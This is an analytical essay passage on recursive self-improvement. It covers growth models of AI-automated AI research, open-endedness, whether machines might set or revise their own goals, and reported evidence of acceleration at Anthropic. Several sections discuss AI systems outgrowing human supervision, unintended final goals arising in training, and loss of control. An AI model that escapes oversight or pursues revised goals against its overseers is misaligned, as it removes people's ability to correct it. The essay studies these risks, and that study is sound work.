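Häggström's reply works best for a machine with one sharply defined goal. He suggests that people try out different aims because they don't clearly know what they ultimately want, if they ultimately want anything. A trained AI might well be in the same position. The CoinRun agent, for example, learned different stand-ins for the coin in different parts of its network. A more capable system with a similar mix might settle on one aim or another as it went along, even without a take-off.

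### The circle between self-improvement and goal-setting

An AI that improves AI needs research questions. If people have to supply every one, they will hold up the research, however fast the machines work. So machines may have to choose their own research tasks before a take-off can get very far.

A take-off might require machines that choose their own tasks, and revising final goals might require a take-off. In that case, machines would first choose tasks, then a take-off would occur, and then machines would revise their final goals. If the same kind of goal-setting both required a take-off and had to come before one, neither could happen. But even the ability to choose tasks can develop by degrees. An AI that picks good small experiments could help to build one that picks good large ones.

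*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) makes the best case that something like task-choosing has to come early. The paper calls a system *open-ended* if it keeps producing things that an observer finds both novel and learnable. In this definition, the observer has seen everything the system produced up to time t and uses it to predict what the system will produce at a later time T. The average error of that prediction is ℓ(t, T).

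- *Novelty:* for any t and T, there is a still later time T′ with ℓ(t, T′) > ℓ(t, T). Something harder to predict is always on its way.
- *Learnability:* if t′ is later than t but earlier than T, then ℓ(t′, T) < ℓ(t, T). Seeing more of the history makes the same product easier to predict.

A television showing random static fails the novelty test, because a viewer who has learned the statistics of the static has nothing left to learn. A television that keeps switching to unrelated channels is always surprising, but it fails the learnability test because earlier channels don't help the viewer predict the next one. The battery laboratory would pass both tests if its designs kept surprising chemists and the earlier designs helped the chemists understand later ones.

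Hughes and colleagues argue that superhuman AI must be open-ended, because it would have to keep making discoveries, and that nobody is likely to be able to collect the necessary data in advance. By their definition, a language model trained on a fixed body of text isn't open-ended for an observer who can model that text. An agent called AdA did better for a while. It trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants, and a program selected the ones AdA could learn most from. But the novelty began to level off after about a month, because neither the world nor the agent's network was rich enough to sustain it.

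So an open-ended system needs a supply of new problems, and producing them is hard enough that researchers call it the "problem problem". Agents that set their own goals are one possible source, but Hughes and colleagues also discuss evolutionary algorithms, people who guide the search, and programs that match task difficulty to an agent's ability. Their argument therefore doesn't show that the machine doing the research must pick its own tasks. In a collection of services like Drexler's, one service could write the problems and another solve them. Whether the collection "sets its own goals" depends, as with Agent57, on what we count as part of the machine.

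If choosing tasks is a precondition for a take-off, P(G given T) is 1, and P(G) can't be lower than P(T). This lower bound is uninformative for small tasks, because machines already choose those, so P(G given not T) is also close to 1. It is more informative about whether machines will choose the direction of AI research as a whole. Someone who puts a 50% chance on a take-off by 2040, and thinks people would be too slow to direct one, must put at least a 50% chance on machines choosing that direction by 2040.

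Machines may also run out of good problems if they look for them only inside a data center. In *The Goodhart Singularity: Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, Reed (2026) disputes the common expectation that superintelligence in every domain will arrive shortly after AI research is automated. He suspects that a general superintelligence could find the problems it needs to practice on only through slow and expensive contact with the real world. If so, AI research could take off without producing the broad understanding that might lead a machine to revise its final goals, and the gap for that sense would shrink.

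Open-endedness also makes control difficult. People can direct a system only if they understand at least some of what it produces. Once they understand none of it, the system is no longer learnable for them, and so by definition no longer open-ended for them, although a machine with a better memory might still understand it. This limit resembles Vinge's event horizon, except that different observers reach it at different times. Hughes and colleagues add that open-ended systems are unpredictable by design and often have no well-defined objective for anyone to edit. These problems could arise without an intelligence explosion, because a system that improved steadily could also become too hard for its supervisors to understand, though Hughes and colleagues think nobody should build such a system.

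### Steady progress to the same place

The economics writer Noah Smith makes a more general argument of this kind in his introduction to Naam's *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), a sceptical guest post on his blog. Smith says he is agnostic about the singularity and doubts that the debate matters much in practice. He thinks AI is improving so quickly that it will probably soon be strongly superhuman in most or all respects. "The AI of 2040 is going to look godlike," he writes, whether or not there is an explosion in 2027.

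Smith gives a reason to raise P(G given not T), and the reason gets stronger for later dates. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that P(G given T) is 0.9 throughout, while P(G given not T) is 0.3 for 2030 and 0.8 for 2045. Raising P(T) from 0.2 to 0.5 then adds 0.18 to P(G) for 2030 but only 0.03 for 2045. Take-off forecasts would therefore matter a good deal for predictions about the next few years but hardly at all for predictions about the middle of the century.

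Smith's argument is about ability, though, and great ability doesn't guarantee any particular kind of goal. The argument works well for choosing tasks. The battery laboratory will be tempted to let its AI pick the chemistry once the AI picks better than the staff do, and it won't matter much whether the AI improved gradually or quickly. The argument also has some force for unintended final goals, since these can develop in ordinary training. It is much weaker for revising final goals because, if Häggström is right, even a godlike machine will usually keep the goal it has.

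Even if Smith is right that we reach the same machines either way, a fast route leaves less time to correct a bad goal, as Carlsmith pointed out. *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), a newsletter post that treats superintelligence in 2027 as a realistic possibility, warns that no plan its author has seen would make a good outcome likely on that timeline, and it also warns against plans that work only if everything happens in 2027.

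## Whether AI research done by AI would keep speeding up

The likelihood of a take-off depends largely on two opposing effects in AI research. Better AI adds research labor, which speeds up progress, but discoveries get harder to make as research advances, which slows it down. Thorstad and Walsh stressed the second effect. Economists have a simple model that includes both.

### The growth model

Let A be the level of AI software, so that when A doubles, the same chips do twice as much. Let L be the amount of research labor. Then

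growth rate of A = g × L^a × A^(−b)

The number g sets the basic pace, and a measures how much extra labor helps. If a is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of progress. If a is 0.5, doubling them raises the pace by only 41%. The number b measures how much harder ideas become to find as A grows. If b is 0.8, each doubling of A cuts the pace by 43% unless someone adds labor.

While people do the research, L depends on hiring. Now suppose that AI does all of it. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the company can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so L grows in step with A. Putting A in place of L gives

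growth rate of A = g × A^(a−b)

This leaves three possibilities:

- If a is greater than b, the growth rate rises as A rises, and A becomes infinite at a definite date.
- If a equals b, the growth rate stays at g, which is ordinary exponential growth.
- If a is less than b, the growth rate falls as A rises. The software keeps improving, but by a smaller percentage each year.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines a "self-sustaining acceleration" as a growth rate that rises with A without any increase in outside inputs such as human labor or chips. It reserves "intelligence explosion" for growth that reaches infinity. If a and b are constant, the two are equivalent.

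An example shows how A becomes infinite. Let g be 1 a year, let A start at 1, and let a = 1 and b = 0.8. The growth rate is then A^0.2, which means that A^(−0.2) falls by exactly 0.2 a year. It starts at 1, so it reaches zero after 5 years, and it can be zero only if A is infinite. The first doubling of A takes about 7.8 months and each later doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, so infinitely many doublings take 5 years in total.

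With a = 0.5, A^0.3 rises by a constant 0.3 a year. After 5 years it is 2.5, so A is about 21.

| Years | A if a = 1 | A if a = 0.8 | A if a = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 13 | 7.4 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 98 | 20 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 3,125 | 55 | 14 |
| 5 | infinite | 148 | 21 |

After one year, the three columns are close enough that a modest measurement error could hide which one we are in. How fast A grows is also a poor guide. If g were 2 in the last column instead of 1, A would be 4.8 after one year and 14 after two, ahead of the column that is about to explode, even though its growth rate would be falling the whole time.

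*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same two conclusions from a similar model. It defines a "reproduction number" that compares the strength of the feedback with how fast research gets harder. When this number is above 1, improvements amplify each other, much as in Yudkowsky's chain reaction. The number can exceed 1 before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be rapid even if the number never exceeds 1.

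### Why the curve stops short of infinity

In the exploding column, a doubling takes less than a month once A passes about 28,000, after about 4.4 years. About a week before the end, it takes less than a day. Nobody can train a new generation of AI that quickly with anything like today's methods, because training runs last months. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, treats the length of these runs as one of the two main obstacles to an explosion.

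Software also has limits. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double that use. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) therefore include a separate parameter in their model for how far software is from its effective limits.

The exponents may also change. Suppose training an AI involves two processes, each using half the computing power, and the AIs doing the research can greatly improve one but not the other. Even if the first process no longer needs any computing power, training becomes only twice as efficient, and then the improvement stops. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "growth spurt" and expect such spurts because AI will very likely be better at some parts of the work than at others.

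So an infinite value of A is a sign that the model has stopped applying. A finite burst could still matter enormously. In the exploding column, A grows a thousandfold in less than four years. If software reached its limits then, sceptics would be right that growth can't be infinite, but this would make little difference to the people living through it.

### What the equation leaves out

The model has no term for goals. Drexler's collection of services and a crowd of ambitious agents would follow the same curve if they did the same research equally well. Goals could affect the curve from outside, as in Chalmers's case of an AI that is unwilling to build its successor, which would reduce labor. But A measures what software can do with a given number of chips, so we can't infer what the software is trying to achieve from any value of A, however large.

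An increase in A would not guarantee better judgment either. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The feedback loop requires only the narrow kind. They think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term, with the gains concentrated in work that is easy to check, such as software and mathematics. That would lend little support to Totschnig's hope that a better understanding of the world might lead a machine to revise its final goals.

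### The computing bottleneck

AI researchers have to test their ideas, and that takes chips. Suppose labor (L) and computing power for experiments (E) matter equally, so that research effort is √(L × E). If E is fixed, four times as many AI researchers produce only twice the effort, and the effective value of a is halved. This alone moves the worked case from the first column to the last, from an explosion after 5 years to a 21-fold improvement.

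The square root is a fairly weak bottleneck, because extra thinking can always partly make up for a shortage of chips. If it couldn't, extra labor would add nothing, the effective a would be zero, and A would reach only about 7.5 after 5 years. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, argues that the effect of AI in any field depends on the share of research tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. Even if a company's AI performed a large share of the tasks very productively, bottlenecks could still hold back its research.

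Experiments are a large expense. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going to experiments. But high spending on experiments doesn't show how well clever researchers could manage with fewer of them. They cite only one attempt to measure this, which looked at how companies responded to price changes and was inconclusive.

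Forethought proposes a way round the problem. Better algorithms have historically reduced the compute needed for experiments and training runs, so a fixed stock of chips could support more and more of them. In the worked case, if every 1% improvement in software reduced the compute needed per experiment by 1%, the effective a would go back to 1. If the reduction were only 0.6%, a would equal b and growth would be exponential. With these numbers, the software explosion therefore requires the compute needed per experiment to fall at more than 60% of the rate at which the software improves.

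Many past improvements worked mainly at large scale, which could make it harder for AI research to keep speeding up. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that algorithms have improved faster for the biggest models than for small ones. If the best new ideas help only in very large training runs, experiments on small models won't reveal them, and a company with a fixed number of chips may be unable to use them. But researchers may have found such ideas because they expected to have more chips every year, and they might look for other kinds if the supply stopped growing.

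In practice, the supply of AI chips probably wouldn't stop growing. The world's stock has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and an AI company whose products improve can earn or borrow the money to buy more. This adds another feedback loop, but a slower one, because it requires building data centers. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data center projects in the first three months of 2026.

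### Estimating the feedback

Past data can say something about a and b even though people did most of the research. If software improved at a steady rate while the number of researchers grew, the extra labor must have just made up for the harder ideas. In the model, this means that

a ÷ b = growth rate of software ÷ growth rate of research effort

A ratio above 1 means that a is greater than b and that progress would accelerate once AI replaced the researchers. In the worked case with a = 1, the ratio is 1.25.

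Under this formula, the eighteenfold rise in hardware research effort that Thorstad cited does not rule out runaway growth. According to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom and colleagues, 2020), doubling the density of computer chips takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. That is only about four doublings of effort. If chip density doubled every two years for 45 years, it doubled more than 20 times, or about five times for each doubling of effort. Ideas got much harder to find, but a growing supply of researchers still made a great deal of progress. The sceptics are right that b is above zero, but their argument also requires b to be greater than a.

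Forethought applied this reasoning to AI software. Image recognition in 2017 needed an eighteenth of the computing power it had needed in 2012 for the same results, so its efficiency doubled every 15 months. Efficiency in training language models doubled roughly every 8 months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. The cost of running language models halved about every 3.6 months, but part of that came from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson chose a doubling time of 6 months for software efficiency, between the figures for training and running language models. They then compared software progress with growth in the number of human researchers and found that software was probably growing faster. In their model, fully automating AI research would therefore cause an explosion, perhaps producing dramatically better systems within months.

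Software that doubles every 6 months quadruples in a year. If research effort tripled in the same year, the ratio would be 1.26, almost exactly the worked case. But measuring effort by headcount makes the ratio too high, because researchers also had many more chips each year, and some of the progress came from running more experiments. With chips held fixed, labor alone would achieve less.

GovAI's later paper *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), by Karthik Tadepalli, models two ways in which AI can add to research. More capable AI can take over more of the tasks, and more efficient AI can do more work per chip on tasks it has already taken over. In the model, an explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. Capability seems to be improving fast enough, while efficiency is "on the knife-edge". An explosion occurred in 49%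 of simulations, which drew the uncertain parameters at random. Uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than all the other parameters combined. The shares needn't add up to 100%, because parameters can also matter in combination.

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop as it works today, before full automation. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score for each AI model. Their condition for a self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three numbers:

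1. *The return to research.* They take software efficiency and research effort each to have tripled yearly, so this is 1.
2. *The effect of better AI on research.* This is the proportional gain in research effort from one more ECI point, and they have almost no direct evidence for it.
3. *The effect of better software on AI.* Past models suggest a value of about 6.5.

The product has to exceed 1, so the unknown number has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the condition would hold at Anthropic if switching to the newer model raised research productivity by more than about 15%.

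To estimate the real figure roughly, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 16 points lower and was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. More recently, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. They think the staff's figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the feedback isn't yet self-sustaining, though it seems to be getting stronger.

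That conclusion depends heavily on the first number. The paper also cites an estimate that software efficiency improves tenfold a year. Using that figure and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% estimate would exceed. In *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a note from the AI evaluation organization METR, two of the authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

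The paper also suggests another way to estimate the missing number, which makes the threshold look harder to reach. It multiplies the value of better AI researchers relative to more of them by the share of research spending used to run them. Older data put the first figure at 0.15 to 0.3, and even at 0.3 the share would have to be about half for the condition to hold. Nobody outside the companies knows the share. The paper suggests it is still low, but OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research computing devoted to running coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

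Naam is more pessimistic about a take-off. He estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, whereas going from 9% to 15% is an increase of only about two-thirds. The gap between these two sceptical estimates, made in the same month, shows how little is known.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt that an explosion is close, in *Are we approaching an intelligence explosion?* (2026). Smith (2026) reports in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* that they find AI progress has accelerated, but each unit of progress has cost more than the last. They also estimate an economic model and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

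The rising cost of each extra ECI point is weaker evidence against an intelligence explosion than it seems. On the figures that Cunningham and colleagues use, each point takes about 17% more effective computing power than the last, so points would get more expensive even if research didn't get any harder. Forethought's model also assumes that ideas get harder to find, and it still produces an explosion. The rising cost makes an explosion less likely only to the extent that it shows ideas are getting harder to find faster than AI can increase research effort.

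### Whether AI research is like mathematics

All these estimates extend past trends, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks are about to break. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), which Smith quotes at length, Patel recalls that models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. By 2026, OpenAI was claiming that one of its models had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours.

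Patel argues that wherever people can check answers and give AI thousands of rounds of practice, the AI goes from worse than most humans to better than the best within a few years. He thinks AI research has the same properties, and that it too rewards great persistence and connecting ideas from neighboring fields. Once AI matches the best researchers, each automated researcher would work day and night at about 10 times human speed, and get through roughly 50 times as much in a week as a human.

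In the model, this argument is about L, so it doesn't establish whether a is greater than b. It still matters, because even a feedback loop that eventually slows can take people well past the point where they can follow what their machines are doing. In the column where growth slows, with a = 0.5, multiplying the labor by 50 at the start immediately raises the pace about sevenfold. The pace then declines as ideas get harder to find, but by the time it returns to its original level, almost three years later, the software is nearly 700 times better. At the original pace, that improvement would have taken six and a half years even if ideas never got harder to find.

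One reason to doubt the comparison with mathematics is that a computer can check a formal proof quickly, whereas the only way to find out whether a new architecture works may be to train a large model with it. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help less with designing architectures than with work that can be tested quickly, such as making existing models run faster. They also mention the worry that AI lacks "taste", the sense of which ideas are worth trying, though there is some evidence against this. When Anthropic compared decisions about what to do next in AI research, its Mythos Preview model beat the human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But that comparison covered only next steps, and the choice of a whole research program is harder to score.

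### From a doubled pace to tenfold uplift

In November 2026, METR reported that AI progress at Anthropic had been about twice as fast as before, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much AI must be helping researchers to produce this acceleration. She works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report. She arrives at a research uplift of about 10 in three steps.

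*From overall progress to software.* Cotra assumes that AI capability depends on the product of training compute and "compute multipliers", which are software improvements that make the compute go further. If training compute is still growing at the same rate, software has to account for the whole acceleration. If the two had contributed equally, doubling overall growth from 1 + 1 to 3 + 1 would require software to improve three times as fast. If software had contributed two-thirds, growth would go from 2 + 1 to 5 + 1, and software would be improving 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the measurement and about how much of the acceleration is due to AI.

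*From software to labor.* She assumes that labor and computing power for experiments are about equally important, as in the square root above. If only the labor has increased unusually fast, it must have grown by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. If labor instead counted for two-thirds of research effort, the range would be about 3 to 5 times, and if it counted for one-third, 8 to 27 times.

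Faster research uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic can't hire people quickly enough to compensate, so AI has to supply more and more labor just to keep progress at double speed. Cotra thinks the uplift needed today, several months into the acceleration, may be about 10, but she calls the figure very uncertain.

By tenfold uplift, Cotra means that it is as if each researcher had ten days for every day that passes outside. This differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people working side by side get in each other's way. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report an uplift of about 12, which fits her result surprisingly well. Such reports are not very reliable, though, which weakens the confirmation. Cunningham and colleagues thought the company's earlier fourfold figure was very likely too high.

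Cotra says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But the assumption that makes her uplift so large also makes compounding harder. If doubling the pace takes about ten times the labor, labor has a weak effect on progress. Doubling the speed of software progress again would take four times as much labor as now, plus whatever the harder ideas require. The same square root turned the explosion in the worked case into a slowdown. METR reported no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. That would be the best reply, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic had the analysis of bottlenecks redacted.

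Cotra's figure is also compatible with the finding that the loop isn't yet self-sustaining. Cunningham and colleagues count total research effort, and if labor is half of that, ten times the labor is only about 3.2 times the effort. Over the 16 ECI points from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.8, effort would then have grown by an average of about 7% a point, less than half of what they require for a self-sustaining loop. Anthropic's internal models presumably score higher than Opus 4.8, which would lower the average. But if nearly all of the gain came in the last seven points, effort would have grown by 18% a point over that stretch, and the loop would already be over the threshold. Telling these cases apart would require measuring how much each new model adds to research, and Cunningham and colleagues would like to see randomized trials that do so.

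## How near researchers think the take-off is, and on what evidence

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, knows better than any outsider how much AI is speeding up its research, but it also has a large stake in what people believe about this. It let METR look at its internal data and publish a conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026) is probably the most direct public evidence on how near a take-off may be.

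### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October, METR's staff studied figures on training and computing power, test scores for models that Anthropic hadn't released, and the company's forecasts for a future model. They also interviewed Anthropic's researchers. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, although AI companies give it access to their models and credits for using them, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

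The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two. METR concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. That range is rightly wider than the confidence interval, which covers only the uncertainty in the slope of a line fitted to the scores and not the chance that the scores might be measuring the wrong thing.

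The result depends heavily on three models that nobody outside Anthropic can test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and reports that they finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged rate of progress. He thinks this interpretation fails once the internal models are included.

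METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, considers the other obvious explanations: a hiring spree, a large amount of new data, or a research breakthrough. Any of these might have started the acceleration, but they don't explain why it lasted. METR's best guess is that Anthropic's use of AI in its own research now accounts for about 80% of it. Other causes probably mattered a good deal in late 2025.

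AI's estimated contribution depends heavily on uncertain figures. If Anthropic's progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 90% of the old pace. AI would supply 80% of that increase, or 72% of the old pace, so without AI's help Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times the old pace. With the same 80% share, AI adds only 24% of the old pace if progress is actually 1.3 times as fast, and 160% if it is 3 times as fast.

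Even the low figure would be interesting, because METR's researchers had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising. They reasoned that, given diminishing returns, some input other than computing power would have to grow a lot.

Staff using the best internal model informally estimated a much larger uplift of roughly twelvefold, about double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little effort and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the company by the same amount. METR (2026) had already complained in May that Anthropic's February risk report relied on a staff survey with too few people and overly coarse questions.

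For the argument about machine goals, how AI helps with research is as important as how much it helps. METR heard that AI mostly helps as an assistant, although there are signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger role. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, summarizes METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own (his statement is printed in full in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). So if METR is right, research at Anthropic doubled its pace while people were still directing it. Premise 2 of the argument, that humans stop directing AI once it improves itself, doesn't follow from fast progress alone.

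The 80% figure calls for caution because Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but thinks that publishing the details would have shown others how to go faster. That is a respectable reason, but a company that only wanted to protect its trade secrets would give it too. METR admits that readers must rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal, and its own team disagreed about how to read the evidence.

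METR says it may be overestimating the acceleration if it has given too little weight to other causes, if the index is weighted toward tasks that are easy to check, or if Anthropic's early growth was unusually slow. It may be underestimating the acceleration if some growth rates are still rising, or if the index understates AI's real-world effects, as it sometimes has. METR's view of bottlenecks changed several times as more information came in, so it isn't confident that the next twelve months will be free of bottlenecks.

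### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own line

Anthropic has a written threshold for this kind of acceleration, in the policy that governs how it handles dangerous capabilities. By the time it gets there, it plans to have made its AI harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. As Cotra summarizes the July 2026 version, the company meets the threshold when two things are true:

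1. It observes or expects overall capabilities progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating the research, not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Anthropic's position shifted within a few months. In its August risk report, it said it didn't believe its models had reached the threshold. In September, it said it had seen no sustained doubling, and its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The documentation for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. In early November, the company wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

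METR thinks Anthropic was slow to see this. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July carried a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. METR also found that the public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Cotra compared METR's assessment with the policy and thinks Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

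The two sides are closer than this suggests, because METR's numbers, even if accurate, don't settle whether Anthropic has reached its threshold. The estimate of 1.9 is just short of 2, and its confidence interval extends well to either side. The policy is about overall progress, while METR's figure is for well-specified tasks. The policy also compares today's pace with the fastest sustained rate of the past, whereas METR compares it with the rate over about a year and a half.

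McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish an analysis within weeks, including where it stands relative to the policy. On 24 November, Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) cited a TechCrunch headline in which Anthropic warned that it was very close to recursive self-improvement. "Very close" could mean many things, since a company might double its pace with AI assistants and still be far from a machine that builds its successor alone.

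### What public models show

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) looked for an acceleration in publicly released models using four measures: the group's own Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, a combined mathematics score, and a score built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes in half its attempts.

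For each measure, the researchers fitted eight curves to the older data and checked how well each one predicted newer data, mainly over the following six months. This is a better test than asking which curve passes closest to all the points, because a flexible curve can always be bent to fit the past. One of the eight was a straight line. Another was the curve that a believer in the singularity would hope for:

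y = a + b ÷ (t₀ − t)

Here t is the date and t₀ is the moment at which the score becomes infinite. The curve rises slowly for most of its length. If t₀ is ten years away, the next year adds b ÷ 90 to the score. With two years left, the next year adds b ÷ 2, or 45 times as much.

Three of the four measures had clearly accelerated compared with a straight line through the data since 2023. A pair of straight lines predicted these three best, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved roughly two to three times as fast. The data therefore fit a one-time increase in the rate of progress in 2024 better than a curve that rises toward infinity. But Epoch AI adds that several accelerating curves also did well on individual measures, and that it can't determine a precise rate.

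WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that companies haven't been training their models for such conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis could easily have missed a change. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. No benchmark measures progress on whatever would let a machine examine its own purposes, and that progress might look different.

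Epoch AI's result also complicates METR's. Reasoning models arrived partway through METR's baseline period, March 2024 to October 2025. If, to use made-up numbers, Anthropic's models improved at a speed of 1 for the first eleven months and 2.5 for the remaining eight, their average speed would be 1.63. Progress at 1.9 times that average would be 3.1, only 1.24 times the speed Anthropic had already reached with reasoning models. METR's finding would then be true, but Anthropic would still be well short of its threshold.

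This is only an illustration, and it leaves out the one-off jump in scores, which would raise the average and make the later speed-up larger. Rodriguez describes a graph whose line suddenly gets about twice as steep around October 2025, which fits badly with a large change eight months earlier. But METR lists unusually slow early growth among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration, and this is one way that could happen.

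Revenue is another possible sign, since customers pay for what works, but the combined revenue of several companies can accelerate even when no single company's does. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total speeds up only because Anthropic becomes a larger part of it. If OpenAI starts with 90% of the revenue and grows 3.5-fold every year, while Anthropic starts with 10% and grows tenfold, the total grows 4.2-fold, then 5.1-fold, then 6.6-fold.

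Ramez Naam, who wrote the sceptical guest post that Smith introduced in September, looked at OpenAI instead. He judged that its results on real research tasks were flat while benchmark scores kept climbing. This doesn't contradict METR, because it concerns a different company and a different kind of evidence, but it makes one of METR's own doubts more pressing. If benchmarks reward tasks that are easy to specify and check, a model can score much higher on the index without getting much better at the messier work that the next model depends on. However, the strongest evidence of acceleration comes from unreleased models, at least one of which finished training after Naam wrote his post.

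Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November, find that the abilities relevant to AI research are improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. Forecasters may therefore have to work with poorer measurements at a time when they need better ones.

### A warning from more than twenty researchers

On 28 September, before METR published its findings, the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy released a paper on the intelligence explosion. The prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio wrote it with OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and others. Stan (2026), in *The window for action may close*, notes that they wrote in a personal capacity.

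Some researchers think that AI that automates AI research could compress years of progress into months or less. In one scenario, a year's worth of advances takes weeks. They estimate that once AI matches expert researchers, a single developer could run a workforce equal to millions of top human researchers. AI could carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028, according to some tentative extrapolations they mention.

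They regard all this as far from certain. *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) lists the obstacles they name: shortages of computing power, parts of the work that are hard to automate, diminishing returns, and the long time that training runs take. They evidently know the sceptics' case, since these are much the same obstacles that Thorstad and Forethought discuss, but they still think governments should prepare. They want governments to know more about how far companies have automated their research, and to have ways to slow or pause it if necessary, because there may be no time to arrange this once an explosion has begun.

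The list of names shows that the idea of an intelligence explosion no longer belongs mainly to philosophers and science fiction writers, and that people who see the internal data at OpenAI and Anthropic take it seriously. It doesn't show that they expect one soon. The authors call an explosion possible, and someone who thinks it rather unlikely could still sign that.

They list loss of control as one of three risks, along with AI outpacing society's ability to adapt and weaker checks on power. As in Carlsmith's account, speed makes bad goals harder to correct. But the 2028 extrapolation is about how long a project AI can handle, and an AI could complete a six-month project while pursuing exactly what its employer asked for.

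### What the forecasts are about

Some forecasters expect the decisive event in 2027 and others after 2100. Much of this gap comes from the questions.

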